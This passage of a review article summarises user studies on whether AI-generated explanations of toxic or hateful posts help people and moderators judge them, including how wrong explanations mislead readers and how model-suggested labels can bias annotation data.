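Expert-written explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on the harmless ones that looked toxic. Explanations by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, raised it by 2.4 points on the toxic posts and lowered it by 2.1 on the harmless ones, so they made no difference overall. With about 113 people in each group, a change of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. All three kinds of explanation, even the name of the targeted group, which was usually one or two words, increased the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15.

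Only six of GPT-3.5's ten explanations of subtly toxic posts were right. One post joked that in Alabama, eHarmony and Ancestry are the same website. eHarmony is a dating site and Ancestry is for tracing relatives, so the joke implies that people in Alabama marry family members. GPT-3.5 explained it as a joke about two unrelated websites. Of the participants who read that explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation and 60.0% of those who read the expert's explanation.

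When GPT-3.5 was right, its explanations could help as much as an expert's. For a post that mocked a transgender person, GPT-3.5's explanation raised the share of correct responses from 39.7% to 60.2%, and the expert's raised it to 58.1%.

The expert explanations effectively revealed whether a post was toxic, because only the toxic posts had a targeted group. Yet when Zhang and colleagues grouped the four responses into "toxic" and "not toxic", participants given these explanations got only 64.1% of the subtly toxic posts right. Some may have ignored the explanation, while others may have understood it but disagreed that the post was toxic. More liberal participants matched the researchers' labels more often, which suggests that disagreement contributed to the low score.

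GPT-4 classified 80% of the subtly toxic posts correctly, but participants did not see its explanations. Current models would probably do better. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them, so the small effect of GPT-3.5's explanations is not a reliable estimate of how much explanations from today's models could help.

### Why the two experiments are hard to compare

The two experiments differed in much more than the form of the explanation, so we can't conclude from them that written explanations help people and highlights don't.

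| | Carton and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 96 Wikipedia comments, many misjudged by the model | 30 social media posts, 20 of them chosen to be hard |
| Question | How many raters called this toxic? | What should a moderator do? |
| Correct answer | opinions of 54 people | researchers' guidelines |
| Explanation describes | words a model relied on | what the post implies |
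| Prediction shown | in four of six groups | not directly |

Highlighting words seems poorly suited to helping people predict how raters will react to a text. Carton and colleagues note that people may have had little trouble spotting the offensive words, but found it hard to predict how others would react to them. In BiasX, by contrast, the difficulty was often that the insult was implied, and the explanation stated it.

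The explanations also differed in quality. Experts who knew the correct answer wrote the most helpful written explanations, while the highlights came from a model that was usually wrong on the chosen comments. BiasX also did not ask people to judge a classifier, and its explanations were only about the posts.

Neither experiment isolated the effect of an explanation's form. That would require showing people the same classifier's errors on the same posts, explained either with highlights or in writing. The posts should include implied toxicity, and the two kinds of explanation should be equally faithful.

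### Persuasive explanations of wrong labels

A language model can write a convincing case for either label. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 argue both that each of 100 tweets was hateful and that it was not. Different people saw different explanations, and 2,400 people in all rated how hateful the tweets were on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings with GPT-3's shorter explanations.

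| Tweet's label | No explanation | Argument that it is hateful | Argument that it is not | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

One-sided arguments clearly moved people's judgements, except when they argued that a hateful tweet was hateful. The researchers also report that explanations misled people about roughly 20% of tweets. That figure is less certain, because it counts any tweet whose majority label differed from the one given without an explanation. A different group of only three people rated each version of a tweet, so some labels would have changed anyway.

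Showing both arguments barely changed the average ratings, but with the shorter explanations many individual labels still changed. Longer, step-by-step arguments for both sides worked better. However, they averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll down to read them in full.

Fact-checking offers clearer evidence, because a claim is either true or false. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people to check claims that others had written to be misleading. When ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict, readers were correct 87% of the time, compared with 61% for people without help. When it reached the wrong verdict, readers were correct 35% of the time, compared with 49% without help. Each group had only 16 people. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests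 that they did not notice the difference.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance. A form of assistance that exposed people to a model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On questions the model got wrong, the change was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

### Arguments for and against

The best recent evidence on reporting harmful posts comes from *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), a study in Germany with 450 participants. The researchers showed each person a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and asked which legal provision the illegal posts broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with reasons, another saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. For the first two groups, the researchers made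 the AI help right for one illegal post and wrong for the other. The table shows how often people chose the correct provision.

| | One suggestion with reasons | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

People were much better at resisting a wrong suggestion when they saw both sides. They may have been slightly less accurate when the AI was right, although that difference was not statistically significant. If the measured figures are accurate, the single suggestion would produce more correct reports only if the AI were right more than about 86% of the time. People also took longer to decide when they saw both sides, with a median of 236 seconds instead of 204.

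The benefit was greatest when the wrong provision was close to the right one, for example when the AI suggested the law against incitement for a case of hate speech. It was much smaller when the suggestion was irrelevant, because people then found the error more easily. Wrong explanations of implied meaning may often resemble the first kind of error, since a plausible misreading of a joke is hard to dismiss quickly.

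The study is limited because many provisions outside the planned errors came with weak or placeholder arguments, which may have narrowed the choice to a few serious candidates and made the correct one easier to find. Participants also picked a law rather than a toxicity label, and the arguments were about the post, not how a classifier had processed it.

### Moderators and annotators

Most participants in these studies were not professionals, but *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves et al., 2024) recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with labelled highlights. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, one label marks "immigrants" as the target and another marks "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison.

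Labelled highlights saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, while the policy rule made no difference to speed. Neither changed accuracy significantly. The researchers had included errors: 10% of posts were harmless but presented as violations, and another 10% broke the policy but came with a wrong explanation.

The harmless posts are the better test of whether moderators can catch errors, because a moderator who believed a wrong explanation of a real violation would still correctly answer that the post broke the policy. Accuracy did not fall on the harmless posts either, so these professionals seem to have been harder to mislead than the crowd workers in other studies. But the explanations did not help them catch more errors. The labels treated as correct also came from crowd workers, whose judgement may be worse than the moderators'.

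In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing legal documents also caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some of its wrong recommendations. Perhaps it is easier to check whether a document meets a legal requirement than whether a short post implies an insult.

People sometimes recognize a bad explanation of hate speech. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations written by language models. They gave explanations of wrong labels lower marks for content but still found them acceptably fluent. However, the annotators had helped create the test data, so they may have known which labels were wrong. A moderator would have to work out whether a label was wrong from the post and the explanation.

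Mistakes that annotators accept can also become harder to find later. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave crowd workers a language model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions made the workers more confident but not faster, and the workers often adopted them. Language models scored significantly higher when they were evaluated against the resulting labels. If a toxicity classifier misses an implied insult and annotators accept its label, the error enters the reference data and later tests will count it as a correct answer.
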